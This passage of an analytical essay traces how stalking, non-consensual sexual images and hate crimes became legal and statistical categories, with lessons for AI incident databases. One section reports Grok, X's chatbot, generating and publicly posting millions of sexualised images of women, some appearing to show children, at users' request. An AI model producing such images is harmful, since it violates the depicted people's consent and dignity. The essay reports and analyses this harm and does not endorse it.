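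The examples mattered because some legislators wrote them into law. West Virginia's 1992 statute applied only to people who pursued a former cohabitant or sexual partner. It would have covered killers like those in Orange County but not the fan who shot Schaeffer, although her death had helped start the movement. People who draft a category for an incident scheme from its first few vivid cases could make the same mistake. If the best-known chatbot cases all involve teenagers, a definition based on them might not cover Colin.

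### How many times, and how frightened?

When harm lies in a pattern, someone has to decide how much repetition counts as a pattern. Most stalking laws require two acts. Mullen and colleagues point out that a second unwanted phone call to a sensitive former partner could then count as stalking. They once evaluated a case that rested on a man walking past someone at an open-air market and looking at them a few times in about an hour. For their own research, they had required at least ten intrusions over at least four weeks, to be sure that everyone in the study really was a stalker. They recognized that this rule would be absurd as law, since a woman who had a man outside her window nine nights in a row would have to wait for a tenth before it counted as stalking.

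They conclude that the threshold should depend on what the label is for. The police need a low one because they may have to prevent violence, while a researcher can accept missing doubtful cases. Later research suggested that two weeks was a more natural boundary, because episodes that lasted longer usually went on for many months, while most of the others were over in a day or so. The first laws could not have used this boundary, because researchers found it only by studying cases that the new category had brought together.

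The level of fear that a definition of stalking requires matters at least as much as the number of acts. In the mid-1990s, Tjaden and a colleague surveyed 8,000 women and 8,000 men in the United States and calculated the results under several definitions.

| Definition | Women, ever | Men, ever | Women, past year | Men, past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High level of fear, based on the model code | 8% | 2% | 1% | 0.4% |
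| A little or somewhat frightened | 12% | 4% | 6% | 1.5% |
| Answered yes to "Have you ever been stalked?" | 12% | 6% | Not given | Not given |

Six times as many women counted as stalked in the past year when the definition required less fear, though the women and their experiences were the same. Men were three times as likely to say they had been stalked as to meet the stricter definition. Even the stricter definition gave 1.4 million victims a year, seven times the 200,000 that people had been quoting before the first national survey.

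### England names the pattern, then the crime

When the House of Lords ruled on Ireland and Burstow, Parliament had passed the Protection from Harassment Act, but the Act wasn't yet in force. It made the pattern itself an offence, so a prosecutor no longer had to show that any single call was criminal. Section 2 covers a "course of conduct" that amounts to harassment, and section 4 covers one that makes the victim fear violence on at least two occasions. Lord Steyn doubted that either section would deal well with silent callers. The maximum sentence under section 2 was only six months, and section 4 required the victim to fear that violence *would* follow, but many victims of silent calls could say only that it might.

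The 1997 Act also did not mention stalking by name, but in 2012 Parliament added two offences that did. Section 2A covers a course of conduct that amounts to stalking. The more serious offence, section 4A, applies when the victim fears violence or when the stalking causes serious alarm or distress that substantially affects her daily life. The second alternative largely meets Lord Steyn's objection, because a woman who has stopped leaving the house does not have to prove what she thinks the caller will do. In 2017 Parliament raised the maximum sentence for stalking to ten years.

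### From 2,885 offences to 129,076

Police in England and Wales recorded 2,885 stalking offences in the year to March 2015 and 129,076, about 45 times as many, in the year to March 2024, according to the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Anyone who saw only the police figures might conclude that stalking had become far more common.

In the Crime Survey for England and Wales, a prevalence survey, the share of people aged 16 to 59 who were stalked each year stayed roughly flat over the decade. The survey counts as stalking two or more incidents that caused distress, fear or alarm, such as being followed or receiving threatening messages. It put the number of victims aged 16 and over at about 1.5 million in the year to March 2024. If stalking had become 45 times as common, there would have been only about 33,000 victims in 2015. Some of the recent survey years rest on a shorter period of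 data collection, but any resulting error could hardly hide a change so large. Because the survey's definition describes what happened to people, the result should depend less on whether they have learned to call it stalking.

The ONS gives three reasons for the rise in the police figures: better recording by the police, changes to the Home Office's counting rules, and victims' greater willingness to come forward. It doesn't estimate how much each contributed, and the two totals alone aren't enough to work this out.

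**Counting rules** change on known dates, and each change can cause a break in the series:

- In April 2014, police forces began to count stalking separately from harassment. The figure of 2,885 is therefore the total for the first year of a new heading, when many officers were probably still using the old one.
- In April 2018, the Home Office told forces to record stalking, harassment or coercive control in addition to the most serious other crime that the victim reported. Before that, an assault could absorb the stalking that led up to it.
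- In 2020, it made stalking the default label for a course of conduct by a former partner.
- In May 2023, it returned to a single record for most such cases, but the course of conduct now usually takes priority over the other crime.

The 2018 and 2020 changes would both have raised the stalking count even if nobody's behaviour had changed. The 2020 change moved cases from harassment to stalking, so for that part of the rise the combined total for the two is a better guide than either figure alone.

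**Recording practice** is how officers record crimes under whatever rules apply. An officer may fail to record a crime, or may enter it under the wrong heading. Training can change this gradually and without any announcement. The National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC, 2025) reported that police had completed the national online course on stalking 88,879 times by January 2025, an increase of 800% since 2023. Police forces told the NPCC that they expect recorded stalking to rise for a while as officers learn to recognise it.

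**Willingness to report** should rise if Felstiner and colleagues' account of naming is right. Mullen and colleagues describe people who once thought of an experience as pestering and now recognise it as stalking. Some of them will go to the police. This effect is the hardest of the three to isolate, because a victim's decision to call and an officer's decision to record the call both add the same entry to police records.

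Even after the rise, the police recorded only about one offence for every 12 victims estimated by the survey. This ratio isn't a reporting rate, because the police count offences rather than people and some experiences in the survey would not meet the threshold for a crime. But it does mean that the higher police figure is probably the better one. The ONS calls the police data a good indicator of police activity, and the 45-fold increase mostly shows the police learning to use the category.

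### How one record can hold two visits or two hundred

The current rules for counting stalking crimes handle repeated incidents in a way that might be useful for AI incident databases. The Home Office's *Crime Recording Rules for Front line Officers and Staff* (2025) normally require officers to record one stalking crime for each pair of victim and offender. Officers add later incidents to the existing record unless the police have already dealt with the offender, for example by charging him, or three months have passed since the last recorded incident. They can allow a longer gap in exceptional cases, such as when a stalker returns on an anniversary.

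Counting a continuous episode as one crime keeps the pattern together, which the older offences never did. But it makes the number of records a poor measure of how much stalking took place. Over a year, a man who calls every night may account for one recorded crime, while a man who turns up every four months may account for three. The same problem arises in the study that treated a continuous episode as a single AI incident, although the police rule at least defines when an episode ends.

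### Where stalking still goes missing

Naming a crime in law doesn't ensure that people use the category. Nearly ten years after stalking laws had spread across the United States, researchers asked criminal justice staff to define the crime. Tjaden reports that one police officer believed stalkers had not committed it until they acted on their threats. Only 13% of the police agencies surveyed gave recruits training on stalking separate from training on domestic violence.

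In November 2022, the Suzy Lamplugh Trust, a charity that runs the National Stalking Helpline, submitted a super-complaint about the policing of stalking in England and Wales on behalf of a group of organisations. A super-complaint lets designated bodies challenge failings across policing as a whole. The Trust complained that officers often missed the pattern of behaviour and treated stalking as separate incidents or as a lesser offence such as malicious communications. The police inspectorate, the College of Policing and the police complaints body investigated and made 29 recommendations, 15 of them to chief constables.

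Stalking is confused with harassment partly because their definitions overlap. Under the recording rules, the same behaviour can appear in both offences, and the offender's fixation and obsession distinguish stalking. An officer taking a first report can list the calls and visits but has to infer the obsession. To correct for this, the rules require officers to reconsider every harassment case and ask why it isn't stalking. The default for former partners serves the same purpose by removing a judgement that officers often got wrong.

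That default could create a new imbalance in the police figures. According to the ONS, partners and former partners accounted for about 21% of the stalking that victims reported in the survey for the year to March 2024. If the rules put ex-partner cases in the stalking category and leave the rest to an officer's judgement, the police figures will overstate the share of stalking committed by ex-partners. The NPCC reports that several forces teach stalking as part of domestic abuse, and that the organisations behind the super-complaint fear victims of other stalkers will get less help as a result.

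The remaining obstacle is software. When a victim reports several crimes together, the police usually record one "principal" crime. This is often stalking, but a more serious offence such as rape can displace it. The police should then add the stalking to the same record as an "included classification". The investigators recommended that every force be able to document and search for these by March 2025. Forces that use the Connect or Athena systems already could. Niche, another widely used system, did not have this facility as standard, and four forces had their own systems. In a force without the facility, an officer who correctly identified stalking within a rape case would have no searchable way to record it.

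While they wait for new software, some forces type the extra offence into the free-text summary or attach a marker to the record. The NPCC calls the free-text method "clunky", but it makes the cases possible to find. Other forces have temporarily gone back to recording the stalking as a separate crime. This lets them count it immediately, but the NPCC warns that it may inflate the crime figures by counting the same case twice.

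## How did sexual images made or shared without consent become a category?

Stalking was hard to prosecute because each act looked trivial by itself, whereas sharing a sexual image once can do most of the damage. *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* (Citron and Franks, 2014) describes a woman it calls Jane, whose former boyfriend posted a naked photograph of her on a website with her contact details. Strangers emailed and phoned her, many of them wanting sex. The police told her he had broken no law. Her state's harassment offence required a course of conduct, and he had posted only once. He might have faced prosecution if he had taken the picture secretly, but Jane had let him take it because he promised to keep it to himself.

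Jane, like Joe in McEwan's novel, could explain exactly what had happened to her, but officials had no category for it. Victims, lawyers and campaigners first tried to fit cases like hers into older categories.

### Copyright, harassment and obscenity

Copyright was a favoured remedy early on. American law protects websites from most liability for what their users post, but not from copyright claims. A woman who took the picture herself owns the copyright and can demand that a site remove it. Levendowski, writing in a New York University law journal, called this the most efficient remedy available because it required no new criminal laws and no limits on free speech. She cited a survey of 864 victims in which more than 80% of the images were selfies.

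That still leaves out anyone who posed for someone else's camera or did not know the camera was there. Citron and Franks add that many site operators ignored removal requests, knowing that few victims could afford a lawyer, and that removing an image from one site leaves the copies on others. They also object that copyright treats the harm as a property matter. A court that upheld such a claim would record it as an infringement, the same category as film piracy, much as a coder might record Colin's estrangement as a £340 loss.

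Victims could also sue for invasion of privacy or emotional distress. One judge awarded $425,000 to a woman whose former boyfriend had posted her photographs on 23 adult websites. But a victim who has lost her job because of the pictures may be unable to pay for a lawsuit. She generally has to sue under her own name, which draws more attention to the images, and the man she sues may have no money to pay damages.

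Harassment law had other gaps besides the need for repetition. In New York, a man posted his former girlfriend's nude photographs on Twitter and sent them to her employer and her sister. A court dismissed the harassment charge because he had not sent the photographs to the woman herself. Holly Jacobs's pictures appeared on hundreds of sites, and Florida prosecutors charged her former boyfriend with cyberstalking. He said that someone had hacked him, and prosecutors dropped the case because they could not justify a search warrant for a misdemeanour. The separate law on sexual harassment applied mainly to workplaces and schools.

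Under obscenity law, whether an image is obscene depends on its content, not on whether the person shown agreed to its release. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh has argued that intimate images disclosed without consent count as obscenity, which the US Constitution's free speech guarantee does not protect. The Supreme Court's test for obscenity considers whether the average person would find that a work appeals to prurient interest, whether it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and whether it lacks serious value. A film could therefore be obscene even if everyone in it agreed to release it, and an ordinary nude that someone stole might not be. McGlynn and Rackley (2017), in *Image-Based Sexual Abuse*, make a similar criticism of the English offences that prosecutors used, which depended on whether a message was "indecent" or an act "lewd".

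### Why a woman in a skirt was not "partially nude"

Voyeurism laws came closest, because legislators wrote them for people who secretly photograph others. Their weakness was that they described the scene too exactly.

In August 2010, two passengers on the Boston trolley reported a man for pointing his phone at women's crotches. The next day a police officer in a dress sat opposite him as a decoy, and he filmed her for about a minute. Prosecutors charged the man, Michael Robertson, with attempting to break a 2004 law against secretly photographing "another person who is nude or partially nude" where that person would reasonably expect privacy. The law defined partial nudity as the "exposure" of certain parts of the body.

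In *Commonwealth vs. Michael Robertson* (2014), the prosecution argued that a camera pointed up a passenger's skirt could itself cause the exposure. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court disagreed. The statute punished photographing a person who *is* partially nude, and the judges reasoned that "is" describes the state of the person, whatever the picture shows, so a passenger in a skirt counted as dressed. The prosecution also argued that a woman expects privacy for the part of her body that her skirt covers. The judges called this "eminently reasonable", but they read the privacy clause as applying only to people who were already undressed.

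The court ruled on 5 March 2014. The legislature passed an amendment the next day, and the Los Angeles Times' *'Upskirting' banned in Boston after governor signs bill* (2014) reports that Governor Deval Patrick signed it the day after that. "It shows they can do it when they want to," he told reporters. Legislators had known about the gap in the law but closed it only after a defendant went free. Florida and New York already had laws against the practice, and proposals to amend the Massachusetts statute had been before the legislature in its previous session.

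The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act Relative to Unlawful Sexual Surveillance* kept the existing paragraph about nudity and added a new one. The new paragraph makes it an offence to secretly photograph a person's "sexual or other intimate parts" under or around their clothing, if a reasonable person would think those parts were hidden from the public. The parts count "whether naked or covered by clothing or undergarments". The amendment could not apply to anything Robertson had already done, but it was cleaner than the House of Lords' response to silent telephone calls, where the judges stretched an old offence and left its gaps in place.

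In *Commonwealth v. Valdeir Aguiar Do Nascimento* (FindLaw), a later defendant argued that the amended wording still failed to protect people in public places, but the court rejected this and upheld his conviction. Therese Murray, then president of the Massachusetts Senate, had predicted in its *Senate Acts To Protect Women's Privacy Rights* that legislators would have to revisit the law "again and again" as technology changed.

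### What the words "revenge porn" left out

By then the press was calling what had happened to Jane "revenge porn". The name helped campaigners because everyone understood it, and it suggested a typical case in which a man takes revenge on a woman who has left him.

Many early laws targeted people who shared sexual images to hurt the person pictured. England's *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015* made it an offence to disclose a private sexual photograph without consent and "with the intention of causing that individual distress". Prosecutors cannot prove that intention merely by showing that distress was the natural and probable result. Someone who sells the pictures, shares them to impress friends or hopes that the person pictured never finds out has a good defence.

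California's 2013 law was narrower still. It required that the offender intended to cause serious emotional distress and that the victim suffered it. It also applied only to someone who "photographs or records" an image and then distributes it, so on its wording it did not cover a selfie a woman had sent to her boyfriend. The new crime therefore helped only women who had not taken their own pictures, the group that copyright had not helped. If Levendowski's survey is representative, the law did not cover about four in five images.

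The limits could have been avoided. New Jersey had passed the first American law of this kind almost a decade earlier, probably before most legislators had heard the phrase "revenge porn". To break that law, a person only had to disclose a sexual image knowing that they had no right to do so. Prosecutors rarely used it, though.

Citron and Franks, who also use the term "revenge porn", want criminal laws that don't require malice. They favor criminal law partly because a man with no savings need not fear a lawsuit, whereas a conviction would stay on his record. Their main argument is about consent. A customer who hands a waiter her credit card has not agreed to let him go shopping with it, and a woman who sends a picture to one person has not agreed to let him show it to everyone. If the wrong is going beyond what she agreed to, the reason for doing so doesn't matter. They write that malice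 requirements create "an unprincipled and indefensible hierarchy of perpetrators".

McGlynn and Rackley criticise the name "revenge porn" as well as the drafting of the law. They argue that "revenge" draws attention to the man's motive, while "porn" suggests that the woman chose to take part and leads legislators to ask whether an image is pornographic enough. Legal Cheek's *Why it's time to rename and reclaim revenge porn* (2017) quotes their view that a criminal law can change behaviour only if its label is "the right one". They propose "image-based sexual abuse", defined as the non-consensual creation or distribution, or both, of private sexual images. The term covers hacked photographs of celebrities, upskirting, recordings of rapes, and pictures doctored to look sexual. Including the word "sexual" also has a practical use, because victims of sexual offences are entitled to anonymity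 in many jurisdictions, which is very important to people harmed by publicity.

It is hard to say how much the old name caused. The English offence sits in a part of the Act headed "Offences involving intent to cause distress etc", directly after an amendment to a 1988 law on malicious letters, so the drafters may simply have borrowed a test they already had. But the name and the test both fitted a vengeful former partner, and anyone who pictured one had little reason to notice who was left out. An incident scheme that opened a class called "AI psychosis", a popular term for delusions linked to chatbots, would similarly risk overlooking people like Colin, who was never psychotic.

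### Objections about speech and breadth

Some lawyers thought a new offence was unnecessary. Shailesh Vara (2014), then a British justice minister, listed for Parliament the existing laws that might apply. When another MP asked how many convictions those laws had produced, he had no specific figures for revenge porn. On the day the new offence took effect, *The offence formally known as revenge porn* (2015), a commentary by the law firm Kingsley Napley, still argued that England had not needed it. The older laws may have worked better than campaigners believed, but nobody could check without a separate category for these cases.

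In the United States, the main objection to criminalizing these images was free speech. The Supreme Court ruled in 2010, in a case about films of animal cruelty, that the government cannot remove protection from a type of speech just because it seems to do more harm than good. Citron and Franks answer that speech on purely private matters receives less protection, and that the Court has suggested this applies to sexual images. *Are statutes criminalizing revenge porn constitutional*, a post on the legal blog Bennett & Bennett, replies that the suggestion was a passing remark, and that the Court has given weight to the difference between public and private matters only in civil cases. Citron and Franks point out that the Court generally applies the same free speech rules to civil and criminal penalties.

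They do accept an exemption for matters of public interest. Their difficult case is Anthony Weiner, a congressman who sent sexual pictures of himself to several women. Voters had good reason to be told the pictures existed, but it is less clear that they needed to see them.

Legislators mostly sided with the campaigners. When New York passed its law in 2019, Citron and Franks noted that it had joined 42 other states and Washington, D.C., but complained that the statute still did not treat the problem as one of sexual privacy. The highest courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have since upheld laws of this kind.

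A better objection to McGlynn and Rackley's proposal is that it is too broad. Their concept includes everyone who forwards an image, and the Scottish Government limited its own law because it did not want to criminalise the "routine sharing of images on social networking sites". They reply that routine sharing causes much of the harm, but they also say that not every form of image-based sexual abuse should be a crime. That distinction is sensible, and incident databases could use it. A category meant to show how cases are related can be much broader than one used to define a crime. It would still need subdivisions, because a single total for upskirting and filmed rapes would not be very informative.

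### Why fabricated images fell outside again

The drafters of the English offence considered altered images and excluded most of them. Under the 2015 Act, an altered photograph is still a photograph, but it does not count as "private and sexual" if only the alteration makes it so. The government's *Criminal Justice and Courts Act 2015 Explanatory Notes* give the example of an ordinary photograph of a person merged with a sexual photograph of somebody else. The Act does not cover images with no photographic element, because it applies only to pictures that actually include something a camera captured.

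The notes explain the effect of the exclusion but do not defend it. The likely reasoning is that the offence punished the disclosure of something private, and a fake discloses nothing. That reasoning does not account for the experience of the woman in the picture, whose employer may be unable to tell that it is fake. McGlynn and Rackley made this point in 2017, before AI tools had made such pictures easy to produce.

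The Online Safety Act 2023 replaced the offence with a new one that took effect on 31 January 2024. Its basic form requires no intention to cause distress, and it covers computer-made images that look like photographs.

| Image shared without consent | 2015 offence | Offence since January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| A real nude photograph | Covered, if the sharer intended distress | Covered |
| A real nude photograph, retouched | Covered, if the sharer intended distress | Covered |
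| A woman's face on another person's naked body | Not covered | Covered |
| A clothed photograph altered to show nudity | Not covered | Covered |
| A realistic nude made entirely by computer | Not covered | Covered, if it shows an identifiable person |

The new offence covers sharing and threats to share, so a man who made fake nudes of a colleague and kept them still committed no crime. A worker at a British helpline told South West Londoner that nothing prevented people from creating such images with AI. In practice she was right. The Data (Use and Access) Act of June 2025 had made it an offence to create them or to ask someone else to, but ministers did not bring that part into force until February 2026.

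The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, made it a federal crime to publish intimate images without consent and expressly included "digital forgeries". For images of adults, prosecutors must prove either that the publisher intended harm or that the publication caused it, whereas California's original law required both. The Act also requires platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, a duty that took effect in May 2026.

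### Grok and the bikini

In the last days of 2025, users of the social network X began replying to women's photographs by asking Grok, the site's built-in chatbot, to put the women in bikinis or undress them further. Grok posted the results in public. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of Grok's output that it had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. *The New York Times* estimated that Grok had produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

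The two estimates cover different periods and use different definitions, so the gap between them is not surprising. Neither is a count of victims, because one woman might appear in hundreds of images and a classifier that processes only the finished picture cannot detect whether the person in it consented.

Sexual images of children were already illegal in both countries, but the laws dealt poorly with images of adults. The English offence of sharing such images was in force, but the offence of creating them was not, and the American duty to remove them was still four months away. Many of the pictures also showed women in swimwear. The Take It Down Act covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini generally falls outside it. English law extends to people covered only by underwear, and whether that includes a bikini is open to argument. Massachusetts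 had met the same problem in the trolley case, where the law described a state of undress and the victim was clothed.

It was also unclear who had shared the images, because a user had asked for each one but Grok's own account had posted it. In January 2026 Ofcom, the British regulator, began investigating whether X had met its separate duties as a platform, which does not require deciding who shared the images.

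The episode is just as awkward for incident databases to record. The AI Incident Database's editors could enter the whole episode as one incident, just as they could a single faked picture of one schoolgirl, while the OECD's monitor would probably split weeks of coverage into several events. Neither count would reflect the scale of the episode. A coder using the Georgetown taxonomy would probably choose "detrimental content", which does not record consent.

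### What the counts mix together

From April 2015, police statistics for England and Wales placed the new offence under harassment. When an MP asked how many young people had stood trial for it, the Home Office replied that it could not identify the exact offence within that heading, according to UK Parliament's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2016). Court statistics gave the offence its own line under "Violence against the person", where the official *Erratum data* (2018) list 74 men prosecuted and 58 convicted in 2015.

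Each police force did have a code for the offence. Dorset Police, for example, could report 12 crimes in 2015, when the law was in force for less than nine months, and 71 in 2021. Statisticians lost this detail when they added the local figures into a national category. That is easier to fix than a missing code, because someone can still add up the forces' figures.

The Online Safety Act moved this conduct into the category of sexual offences. The police recorded 209,079 sexual offences in the year to March 2025, 11% more than the year before, and the ONS attributes over half of the increase to two offences that the Act created. End Violence Against Women's *Latest data shows image based abuse and cyberflashing are behind increase* (2025) reports around 13,000 of these new offences. Without them, the rise would have been roughly 4%.

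Some of those 13,000 cases would previously have counted as harassment, so part of the increase in sexual offences is a transfer from that category. Others, such as fakes and pictures shared for a laugh, would not have been crimes of this kind before. The figure also includes cyberflashing (sending someone an unwanted picture of genitals), which is a different act with a different victim. Under the heading for intimate images, the police count threats together with sharing, and real photographs together with fabricated ones, so the national total doesn't show how many cases involved AI. The national crime survey showed no significant change in sexual assault over the year, but that figure does not measure the sharing of images.

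A label that mentions AI can mislead just as easily. American technology companies must report suspected images of child sexual abuse to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which tracks how many reports involve generative AI. It counted about 67,000 in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. In January 2026, Bloomberg reported that the total for 2025 had passed one million, and that the vast majority came from Amazon, which had been scanning data it meant to use for training AI models. Amazon had found the images by comparing the data with records of known abuse material, so the rise in reports was weaker evidence of a surge in AI-made abuse images than it had seemed.

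So the label covers two different things. A newly generated image may lead police to an offender, and perhaps to a child they can protect. An old photograph in a training set is evidence of past abuse and of a dataset that needs cleaning. NCMEC said it could do little with Amazon's reports because they did not show where the images had come from. AI-made images may well have increased sharply too, but the total is not enough to tell by how much. An extra field on the form, recording whether a model had produced the image or a company had found it in training data, would have separated the two.

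## What happens to hate crime statistics when categories are added?

Police in the United States record an assault or an arson as they normally would, then fill in one more field to show whether the offender acted out of bias, and against which group. The FBI's *Hate Crime Data Collection Guidelines and Training Manual* (2022) explains that hate crimes are traditional offences with a particular motive, so there was no need to create a new crime. To add a category, the FBI only has to add a code to the list, but the code is useful only if officers notice the bias, choose the right code and send in the result.

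### How an assault becomes a hate crime

In one of the manual's training cases, a man runs past a Sikh pedestrian, shoves him to the ground, pulls off his turban and shouts that his kind aren't wanted in the neighbourhood. The victim suffers a concussion.

The officer who takes the report has to notice signs of bias and mark the case as a suspected hate crime. The manual advises officers to refer doubtful cases, though a racial slur alone is not enough. Officers can miss bias when there is another plausible explanation. The manual warns that many officials see attacks on disabled people as "crimes of opportunity", in which the offender merely picked an easy target.

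A specially trained colleague or unit then reviews the file under a stricter test. The facts must be enough to lead a reasonable and prudent person to conclude that bias motivated the crime, at least in part. Reviewers look for slurs, symbols left at the scene, a significant date or similar attacks nearby. The stricter test prevents officers from labelling crimes on a hunch, but reviewers may find little evidence if the attacker said nothing. They also never see cases that the first officer failed to mark.

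The next step is to choose a code. In a second version of the turban case, the attacker shouts about Arabs, and the manual codes the assault as anti-Arab. The code depends on what the offender believed, even if he was wrong. Police record a victim's age, sex, race and ethnicity but not religion, so a Sikh attacked as an Arab does not appear in the data as a Sikh. In another training case, a man shoots six women at Asian spas and tells the police he wanted to "eliminate temptation". The correct code is anti-female, so a researcher who searches for anti-Asian crimes will not find the case.

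Officers who find no facts suggesting bias enter "none", so those who ruled bias out and those who never considered it make the same entry. Ambiguous cases are coded "unknown", but under the manual, agencies should have few or none of these left at the end of the year. This encourages them to finish their investigations, but the annual figures then barely show how often the police could not tell whether bias was involved.

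Finally, state and local police, who handle most crime, decide whether to send their data to the FBI. Federal agencies are required to send theirs.

### Which kinds of bias count

The manual acknowledges that people are also biased against the rich, the poor, the elderly, smokers and people who dress differently, but the FBI counts only the kinds of bias that Congress has listed.

| Bias | Decision to count it | Counting began |
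|---|---|---|
| Race, religion, sexual orientation, ethnicity | Hate Crime Statistics Act, April 1990 | First figures from agencies across the country, 1992 |
| Disability | Amendment, September 1994 | January 1997 |
| Gender, gender identity | Amendment, October 2009 | 2013 |
| Anti-Sikh, anti-Hindu and anti-Arab codes | FBI decision, 2013 | 2015 |

Congress had to amend the law before the FBI could count bias against disabled people or women, and each time the FBI took more than two years to start. Counting bias against Sikhs, Hindus and Arabs did not require an amendment, because the law already covered religion and ethnicity and the FBI only had to divide its existing categories.

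States can track types of bias that the FBI does not. California, for example, counts bias against people because of their citizenship status. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Releases 2025 Hate Crime Report* (2026) gives 16 such events in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The numbers are small, but they come from a period of intense conflict over immigration, and the national figures have no category that would show this change.

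### What "other" showed after 11 September

In 2001 the FBI had a code for anti-Islamic crimes but none for crimes against Sikhs or Hindus. Its only ethnic categories were anti-Hispanic and "other ethnicity/national origin". A witness before a state committee of the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights had looked for an Arab category in one city's statistics and found none. The FBI seemed to file anti-Arab crimes under "other".

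Dawn's *Hate crimes against Muslims up by 1600pc* and Fox News' *FBI: Hate Crimes Down in 2002* (2003) reported the following FBI figures for those years.

| Incidents | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Islamic | 28 | 481 | 155 |
| Other ethnicity/national origin | 354 | 1,501 | 622 |
| All hate crimes | 8,063 | 9,730 | 7,462 |

Newspapers led with the anti-Islamic figure, which had risen by about 1,600%. But the residual class grew by 1,147 incidents, two and a half times the anti-Islamic increase and about two-thirds of the net national increase. Ethnic bias motivated 21.6% of single-bias incidents in 2001, according to the FBI's *Hate Crime Fact Sheet* (2002), compared with 11.3% in the FBI's release for the year before. More police agencies took part in 2001, which explains some of the rise, but probably very little, because their number grew by under 3%, from 11,690 (Jewish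 Virtual Library, *Anti-Semitism in the United States*) to 11,987 (Minnesota Daily).

The growth of "other" was good evidence that something had happened to people whom the codes did not name, but it gave little indication of who they were. Kaufman (2002), writing for a US government news service, listed Arabs and South Asians among the groups in the ethnic heading. Readers of the total could not tell an attack on a Syrian shopkeeper from one on a Sikh taxi driver, or either from the kinds of incident counted there in 2000. The FBI wrote that the increases were "presumably" a result of the September attacks. That was almost certainly right, but the explanation came from the news, not the category. If the same 1,147 incidents had built up over ten years, with no well-known event to explain them, they might well have been dismissed as random variation.

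The category's count fell in 2002 but was still 76% above its 2000 level, and the published total did not show which group was still suffering more attacks. The total also left out victims who did not report. In the Los Angeles Times' *Hate Crimes Against Muslims Soar, Report Says*, Islamic leaders spoke of countless immigrants who had been afraid to do so.

Researchers also tend to use named categories. Pew Research Center's *Reported anti-Muslim hate crimes spiked to record levels in 2001* charts anti-Islamic hate crimes from 1999 to 2025. Pew notes that the counts leave out crimes against ethnic groups such as Arabs and South Asians, so the chart omits the category that grew most in absolute terms.

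### How Sikhs got a code

Four days after the September 11 attacks, a man in Arizona shot dead Balbir Singh Sodhi, a Sikh petrol station owner who wore a turban. Before 2015, officers could file such an attack as anti-Islamic if they thought the attacker had mistaken his victim for a Muslim. Otherwise, they could file it under "other" religion or "other" ethnicity. None of these categories would have let anyone count attacks on Sikhs.

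Sikh organisations had spent years asking for a code. In August 2012 a white supremacist killed six people at a Sikh temple in Oak Creek, Wisconsin. The following month Harpreet Singh Saini, whose mother was among the dead, asked a Senate hearing to give her "the dignity of being a statistic". The FBI agreed to add the code in 2013. According to the manual, the Anti-Defamation League, a coalition on hate crime, and Sikh, Hindu and Arab groups then helped the FBI write training cases based on victims' experiences. The campaigners therefore influenced both the new category's name and how officers would recognise it. They also had an undeniable event, a spokesman whom senators wanted to hear and a request that needed no new law, and a group without these advantages could have waited much longer.

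Recorded anti-Sikh incidents rose from six in 2015 to 228 in the preliminary figures for 2025, according to the Tribune's *Sikh hate crimes surge 3,800% in a decade in US*. But 2015 was the first year of the anti-Sikh code, and the FBI told Colorlines it would accept the new data whenever states and agencies were ready to send it. The low starting figure mostly reflects how few officers were using the code, as with England's first separate count of stalking.

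Older categories rose too, though by less. Axios' *Hate crimes against Latinos and Sikhs hit record high in 2025* (2026) reports a ten-year increase of 239% for anti-Latino crimes and 88% for all hate crimes. So attacks on Sikhs may well have become more common, but nobody can say by how much. A national survey could check the police figures for stalking, but an ordinary one would reach too few Sikhs to check the figures for anti-Sikh crimes, because Sikhs are such a small share of the American population.

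The code also counts only crimes motivated by hostility to Sikhs, not every attack on a Sikh. If an attacker mistakes a Sikh for a Muslim, officers must still code the crime as anti-Islamic. The manual also tells them to use the anti-Islamic code if the attacker mistakes the victim for a Hindu. This looks like a drafting error, since the manual's rule about mistaken beliefs would make that crime anti-Hindu. Officers who follow the instruction will wrongly add the crime to the anti-Islamic total.

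### Why the FBI counts so few

The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) reports 10,881 hate crime incidents with 13,438 victims. The Bureau of Justice Statistics used the national survey of crime victims to estimate an average of about 247,000 hate crime victimisations a year between 2005 and 2019, or about 18 for every victim in the FBI's latest count. The FBI's totals were lower in most of those years, so comparing the same years would probably show a wider gap.

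Part of the gap comes from differing definitions. The survey counts a victim's belief that bias was the motive if, for example, the offender used hateful language, whereas an American police officer needs more evidence than a slur. Underreporting accounts for another part, since slightly more than half of hate crime victimisations in earlier rounds of the survey never reached the police. Even without those, more than 100,000 a year remain, about eight times the number of victims in the FBI's data. Most of the cases that victims do report seem to be lost between the first officer's notes and the national file.

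Agencies that find no hate crimes can send the FBI a "Zero Report", which distinguishes them from agencies that sent nothing. In 2025, 16,791 agencies took part, 85.9% of those enrolled. They reported 10,881 incidents in total, so at least 5,900 agencies must have reported none. The true number is surely much higher, because large cities report many incidents each. A Zero Report from a large town may mean that nobody was looking, but it looks the same as a believable one from a village with two officers. An agency also counts as taking part if it sends a single report for the year, so the 85.9% overstates how complete the data are.

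The FBI's hate crime statistics can omit even notorious crimes. In August 2016 a man in Tulsa, Oklahoma, shot dead his neighbour Khalid Jabara after years of anti-Arab abuse towards the family. A year later a white supremacist drove his car into a crowd in Charlottesville, Virginia, and killed Heather Heyer. Prosecutors won hate crime convictions in both cases, yet neither death appeared in the statistics. The convictions would not have corrected the omission automatically, because the manual tells agencies to update a record when their own investigation changes the finding on bias, but not because of what a court, jury or prosecutor decides. In 2021 Congress passed a law, named after the two victims, that offers grants for better reporting but does not require local agencies to report.

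All this makes small changes hard to interpret. Among agencies that reported for at least six of the same months in both years, incidents fell by 7% from 2024 to 2025. Hate crime may have declined, as violent crime did, but the police figures are also consistent with fewer victims coming forward. Asian Americans Advancing Justice's *FBI Hate Crime Data Reveals Persistent Threats to Asian Americans* offers the second explanation, saying that immigrants trust the authorities less and that cuts to federal programmes have left fewer people to help victims report.

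### England asks the victim

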